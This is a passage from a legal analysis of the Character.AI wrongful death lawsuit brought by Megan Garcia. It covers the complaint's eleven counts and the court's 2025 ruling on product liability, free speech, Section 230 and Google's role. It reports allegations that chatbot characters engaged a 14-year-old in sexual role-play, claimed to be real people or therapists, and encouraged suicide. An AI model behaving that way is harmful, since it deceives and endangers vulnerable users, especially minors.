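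One exception to the rule lets a judge admit a later change as evidence that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes that it was. If Character Technologies had told a jury that it couldn't keep teenagers away from romantic role-play, Garcia's lawyers could have cited the ban of November 2025 in response. The company could have avoided this by conceding that such limits were possible and arguing only that it had no duty to impose them earlier.

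The rule applies to changes made after the injury, so it would also cover those made before Garcia sued, such as the new age rating. Her lawyers cited that rating to prove that a warning to users under 18 was feasible, which the rule allows. They added in the same sentence that it "came far too late for Sewell". A jury might easily take that to mean the old rating was wrong, and the rule would not have let the lawyers use the change to prove that.

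## The eleven claims and what the court made of them

*Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship* contains Garcia's eleven legal claims, called counts, some against every defendant and others against Character Technologies alone.

| Count | Claim | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
| I | Strict liability: failure to warn | All |
| II | Strict liability: defective design | Character Technologies and Google |
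| III | Negligence per se (breaking laws against the sexual abuse and solicitation of minors) | Character Technologies |
| IV | Negligence: failure to warn | Character Technologies |
| V | Negligence: defective design | Character Technologies |
| VI | Intentional infliction of emotional distress | All |
| VII | Wrongful death | All |
| VIII | Survivor action | All |
| IX | Unjust enrichment | All |
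| X | Violation of Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act (FDUTPA) | All |
| XI | Loss of consortium (a child's love and companionship) | All |

Garcia pleaded failure to warn and defective design each twice, once under strict liability and once under negligence. Under strict liability, a maker is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was careful. Negligence requires proof of carelessness, but it doesn't depend on the app being a "product". If the court decided that software was not a product, Garcia would still have the negligence claims, at least against Character Technologies.

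The wrongful death, survivor and consortium counts set out what Sewell's estate and his mother could recover if she proved one of the other claims. They allege no new wrongdoing. The complaint's opening summary brings the negligence per se claim against Google as well as Character Technologies, but the count itself names only Character Technologies.

Judge Conway never ruled on this version. The court said on its own initiative that it couldn't determine whether it had jurisdiction without knowing Google LLC's citizenship, according to Law360's *Mother Details Jurisdiction In Suit Alleging Character.AI Led To Son's Suicide* (2024). A limited liability company has the citizenship of each of its owners, so its headquarters address isn't enough to establish citizenship. The amended complaint supplied the missing details and was somewhat longer, with the FDUTPA allegations moving from around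 paragraph 390 to around paragraph 417.

Judge Conway signed her ruling on the amended complaint on 20 May 2025, and it entered the court record the next day (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, *Order*, 2025). Google and the founders had objected that Garcia's lawyers lumped the defendants together. Conway agreed that the complaint was "not a model of clarity" but found it clear enough to answer. She dismissed the emotional distress claim and let all the others proceed.

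### Defective design

Garcia's lawyers had to argue that Character.AI is a product because her strict liability claims depended on it. They pointed out that the installed app has a definite appearance and place on a phone, that users navigate it by swiping, and that everyone gets the same copy from an app store. They also argued that downloadable software, though intangible, counts as a "good" under the Uniform Commercial Code, a body of commercial law that US states have adopted. The point about identical copies is only partly right, because the harm Garcia alleges came from conversations that the model generated specifically for her son.

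Garcia's lawyers described the defect with three borrowed terms. "GIGO", short for "garbage in, garbage out", refers to training the model on toxic and sexual material, allegedly including child sexual abuse material. The "Eliza effect", named after a 1960s chatbot, is people's tendency to credit a program with human understanding. "Counterfeit people" are characters that pass as human. The lawyers alleged that this combination, without adequate safeguards, exposed children to sexual exploitation, unlicensed therapy and encouragement to kill themselves.

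To support their claim that the app was unreasonably dangerous, the plaintiffs cited a former Google engineer who had said that similar technology was sentient. The engineer's belief doesn't make the technology dangerous, but it illustrates the Eliza effect, because if someone who worked with AI for a living could be convinced, a teenager could be too.

The complaint lists seven safer designs:

- restricting the app to adults
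- making everyone pay the subscription fee, as a way of keeping children out
- giving clear warnings inside the app
- providing easy ways to report harm
- offering parental controls
- setting defaults that protect privacy and young users
- removing the features that make the software seem human

Some of these proposals would have done little for Sewell. He paid for a subscription himself, so a compulsory fee would probably not have kept him out. An adults-only rule works only as well as the age check behind it, and parental controls help only parents who know about the app. Removing the human features would most directly address what Garcia alleges went wrong, but it is the vaguest proposal. A company can easily delete typing dots and "uhm", but it would find it harder to separate a character's declarations of love from the role-play that many users come for.

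Character Technologies answered that its app is a service. Florida's Supreme Court follows the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of US law. The Restatement gives a car, a water heater and a chair as examples of products but doesn't define "product". Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products. In one case a mother alleged that a video game had inspired a player to stab her son, and the court rejected her product claim because the harm came from the ideas in the game.

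Judge Conway relied partly on a Florida trial court's decision in a case against the ride-hailing company Lyft. The plaintiff had been hit by a Lyft driver and claimed that the company's app had distracted the driver. The court treated the app as a product because the claim concerned a defect in the app, not an idea expressed in it. Judge Conway applied the same distinction to Garcia's allegations. She treated the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content, and the lack of age checks and reporting tools, the characters' human mannerisms and users' inability to exclude indecent material as design. She held that Character.AI is a product only so far as the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

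This division is harder to apply to Character.AI than to Lyft. A screen can distract a driver whatever it shows, whereas the harm Garcia alleges came from what her son read. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects". Read broadly, that reasoning would turn almost any complaint about content into a complaint about design, since every reply depends on how the company built the app. The claim about the missing age check is stronger because the omission would be a fault whatever the characters wrote.

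Clay Calvert, writing for AEI, argues that the case depends on whether a chatbot's words caused harm. Garcia's lawyers had tried to answer this in March 2025 by arguing that the defendants designed a chatbot they knew, or should have known, would produce such words, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*. Although that claim is about design, a jury would still have had to read the conversations to decide whether the design caused the death.

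Chambers' legal guide *Product Liability and Safety 2026* treats the ruling as applying to chatbots an approach that courts had already taken to social media. Other companies still dispute this approach. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that in October 2026 OpenAI asked a Florida federal court to dismiss three lawsuits over a mass shooting at Florida State University, arguing in part that ChatGPT can't be considered a product.

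### The other claims

A negligence claim fails unless the defendant owed a duty of care. Florida law doesn't normally make anyone liable for another person's suicide, but a hospital, for example, takes on a duty when a patient enters its custody. Garcia's lawyers argued that Character Technologies had a special relationship of this kind with the children it allegedly targeted. Judge Conway noted that they had cited no authority for basing such a duty on control over an app.

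She instead found a duty under a 1992 Florida Supreme Court decision, which requires anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others to take care if they can control the risk. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers and released the app anyway. Jane Bambauer, in *AI, Free Speech, and Duty*, objects to making a promising industry keep people safe from "their own expressive explorations". That objection is more persuasive for adults than for a 14-year-old. After the ruling, Garcia would still have had to prove that the defendants were careless and that their carelessness caused her son's death.

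The judge allowed the failure-to-warn claims to proceed. The defendants argued that Garcia hadn't alleged any habit of reading warnings or monitoring her son's devices. The judge knew of no rule that required her to allege this, and accepted as sufficient Garcia's claim that she would have stopped her son from using the app had she known of its dangers.

Negligence per se treats the breach of a protective law as carelessness in itself. Garcia relied on a Florida statute that makes it a crime to intentionally simulate sexual activity live online for a viewer whom the offender has reason to believe is under 16. Both sides had offered only bare assertions about whether written role-play counts, so Judge Conway let the claim go ahead without settling the question. Garcia might have struggled with the claim later because the statute applies to a "person" who acts intentionally. She would probably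 have had to prove that the company or its staff meant the app to simulate sexual activity.

For the FDUTPA claim, Garcia had to allege a deceptive or unfair practice that caused actual loss. The judge accepted that characters that insist they are real people could be deceptive, and that Garcia had alleged her son believed them. But she noted that Garcia never specifically alleged he thought the "therapist" characters were licensed. The claim therefore depended heavily on whether Sewell thought Daenerys was real, one of the least certain facts in the case.

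Unjust enrichment makes a defendant give back a benefit it would be unfair to keep, in this case Sewell's subscription fees and data. Character Technologies argued that he had received the app's features in return, but Judge Conway wasn't ready to decide that these were adequate compensation for his personal data. Google argued that it had received nothing directly from him. The judge agreed that access to models trained on users' chats would be too indirect a benefit, but Garcia also alleged that Google had access to the chats themselves. The judge let that allegation stand but warned that the evidence might disprove it.

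The emotional distress claim failed because Florida law sets a very high standard for outrageous conduct, usually requiring offensive physical contact, and everything here happened through a screen. The defendants' conduct was also directed at Sewell, not Garcia, and she wasn't present when it happened. The judge didn't allow her to rewrite the claim. Its dismissal probably mattered little to Garcia, since the survivor and consortium counts also sought compensation for her mental suffering.

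### Are a chatbot's replies speech?

The defendants' broadest argument was that the First Amendment barred every claim. In its January 2025 motion to dismiss, Character Technologies compared the case to failed lawsuits over music, films, television and video games, according to George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). The company relied on its users' right to receive speech "regardless of its source", a phrase from a later brief quoted in the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

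Judge Conway allowed the company to assert that right for its users. She compared the company to a beer seller that the Supreme Court had let challenge a law against selling to young men. But the company also had to show that the characters' replies were speech, and its lawyers argued mainly by analogy with video games and social media. She wanted to know how a chatbot is similar to them. She reasoned that speech is expressive, and that the lawyers had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech.

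Judge Conway drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the Supreme Court. Barrett had asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves a large language model to decide which posts are hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's replies looked more like that situation, and she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that they were speech.

The ruling leaves open whether the chatbot's replies are protected speech, although some accounts suggest otherwise. Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law summarised it as holding that the replies are not protected because no human intended them. The judge did not go that far, and the company could have tried again with more evidence.

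Barrett's opinion also fits the case awkwardly, because she was asking whether a platform expresses itself through its software, whereas Character Technologies relied on its users' right to read the replies. A reader's interest in a text doesn't obviously depend on whether a person intended each line. A student law review article, *The Listener's First Amendment*, points out this tension in the ruling.

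Critics worry about where the reasoning could lead. The digital rights group EFF, which filed a joint brief with the Center for Democracy and Technology, warns that without First Amendment protection a government could ban chatbots that criticise it. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) stresses how widely people now use AI to communicate and find information. These are good reasons to give chatbot output some protection, but they don't settle how much a company should have when it is sued over a child's death.

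The best defence of the ruling is that it came early in the case. *TLPC Files Amicus Brief in First U.S. Case*, by Neven Grigic, describes a brief that a law school clinic wrote for three youth organisations. The brief argued that the characters' replies lack human intent, drew an analogy with copyright, and urged the court to gather facts before deciding. In May 2025 the judge had no evidence about how far the company had shaped what its characters wrote. Waiting for that evidence makes sense if the free-speech question depends on the company's choices, but less sense if it depends on users' right to read. Delay also hurts the defendant, because a free-speech defence is worth much less after years of litigation.

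Winning this argument might not have ended the case, because the First Amendment doesn't protect all speech, and a missing age check or reporting button is hard to describe as speech.

In July 2025 Judge Conway refused to let the defendants appeal her ruling immediately, and the case settled before any higher court could review it. Because she is a trial judge, her ruling doesn't bind other courts. The law firm Davis+Gilbert contrasts it with a Georgia state court ruling which suggested that chatbot output could be expressive speech. In April 2026 another federal judge allowed a wrongful death suit against OpenAI to continue, but that dispute was about parallel proceedings in state court, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In the Florida State University litigation, a victim's widow argued that the First Amendment does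 not shield OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

### Section 230

Garcia's lawyers also anticipated a defence under Section 230, which protects online platforms. They called the app an "information content provider", the statute's term for anyone at least partly responsible for creating content. Judge Conway's order doesn't discuss the issue.

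Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, made a similar argument about ChatGPT, telling the Daily Journal that Section 230 doesn't protect OpenAI because OpenAI is the publisher of what ChatGPT writes. The argument is slightly harder to make for Character.AI, whose users write the characters' greetings and descriptions. But Section 230 doesn't protect a company from claims over content it is even partly responsible for creating, so the users' contributions probably wouldn't have protected Character.AI, except perhaps for lines that a user had written or edited.

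This position is in tension with Garcia's answer on free speech. To avoid Section 230, her lawyers treated the replies as the company's own content, and to avoid the First Amendment, they denied that the replies were speech. Both can be true, since a company can be responsible for text without meaning to express anything by it. But stronger proof that the company controlled the replies would also have made them look more like its speech.

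### Google, the founders and Alphabet

Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app and had only invested in Character Technologies and sold it services. Garcia's lawyers answered with two theories. One was that Google had made a component of the app. A component maker can be liable if its part was defective, or if it substantially helped to build the part into the product and this made the product defective. Judge Conway said that Google would not be liable merely because Character Technologies had used technology that Google had made public. But Google could be liable if, as Garcia also alleged, it had contributed intellectual property, the underlying model was first built at Google, and the app could not have existed without Google's computer chips.

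The other theory, aiding and abetting, is a reason for holding Google responsible for Character Technologies' wrongs rather than one of the eleven counts. It requires substantial help and actual knowledge of the wrong. The judge found the alleged help substantial because Google had tailored its cloud services to the startup's needs, in exchange for a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. She contrasted this with a Supreme Court case about Twitter, which terrorists had used in the same way as everyone else.

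On the question of knowledge, she relied on allegations that Google's own reports and researchers had identified dangers in LaMDA. This looks like the weaker half of the theory, because knowing that one model had risks is different from knowing that another company was supplying children with a defective product. The research the judge quoted was a published 2021 paper by Emily Bender and colleagues about people reading too much meaning into generated text. Garcia's lawyers seem to have thought they needed more, since their July 2025 complaint added detail about Google's alleged help, according to MLex's *Florida parents file amended US complaint against Character Technologies, Google* (2025).

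The founders argued that a Florida court had no power over them because they lived in California. Garcia's lawyers conceded that the ordinary rules didn't give the court jurisdiction over the founders and relied on the "alter ego" exception. For this exception, her lawyers would have to show that the founders completely controlled the company, that they had used it for a fraudulent or improper purpose, and that this misuse had caused the harm. The improper purpose would probably have been the hardest to show. Garcia's main argument for it was that the founders had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules, but this allegation rested largely on inference.

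Judge Conway left the matter open and gave Garcia 90 days to look for evidence. MLex's *Character.AI co-founders argue they don't belong in Florida lawsuit over teen's suicide* (2025) reports that both founders then renewed their objections. Garcia replied that they had known the dangers and taken part in the misconduct, according to *Character Technologies Defendants Belong In Florida Court, Family Says* (Mealey's, 2025).

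Garcia chose to drop Alphabet from the case. Her lawyers told the judge at a hearing on 28 April 2025 that they wanted to dismiss the company without prejudice, which left her free to sue it again.

### What Garcia asked for

Garcia sought money for her son's pain and suffering, his medical care and lost future earnings, and her own loss of his company. The smaller items included his subscription, his therapy and the cost of driving him to weekend detention. She also asked for punitive damages, which punish a defendant and deter others. Her lawyers did not specify a total amount.

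She also wanted the company to warn children and parents that the app was unsuitable for minors, and to filter both what users typed and what the characters replied. The company would have to account for the data it had taken from children, including how it collected the data, which models it trained on the data and which businesses received it. From then on, it would have to label and track such data and limit its use in training.

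The most drastic request was for algorithmic disgorgement, a court order to delete models or algorithms built with improperly obtained data. Garcia's lawyers ranked it the most severe of their data remedies but also the easiest to administer. It probably is easier for a court to check that a company has deleted a model than to check how it handles every child's chats. But nobody can simply remove one boy's conversations from a trained model, so the order would also have destroyed what the company had built from everyone else's data.

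A deletion order might not have covered every copy of the company's model either, because Google had licensed it by the time Garcia sued. Her closing request sought judgment against Character Technologies alone but an injunction against "Defendants", so it was unclear whether Google would have had to delete anything.
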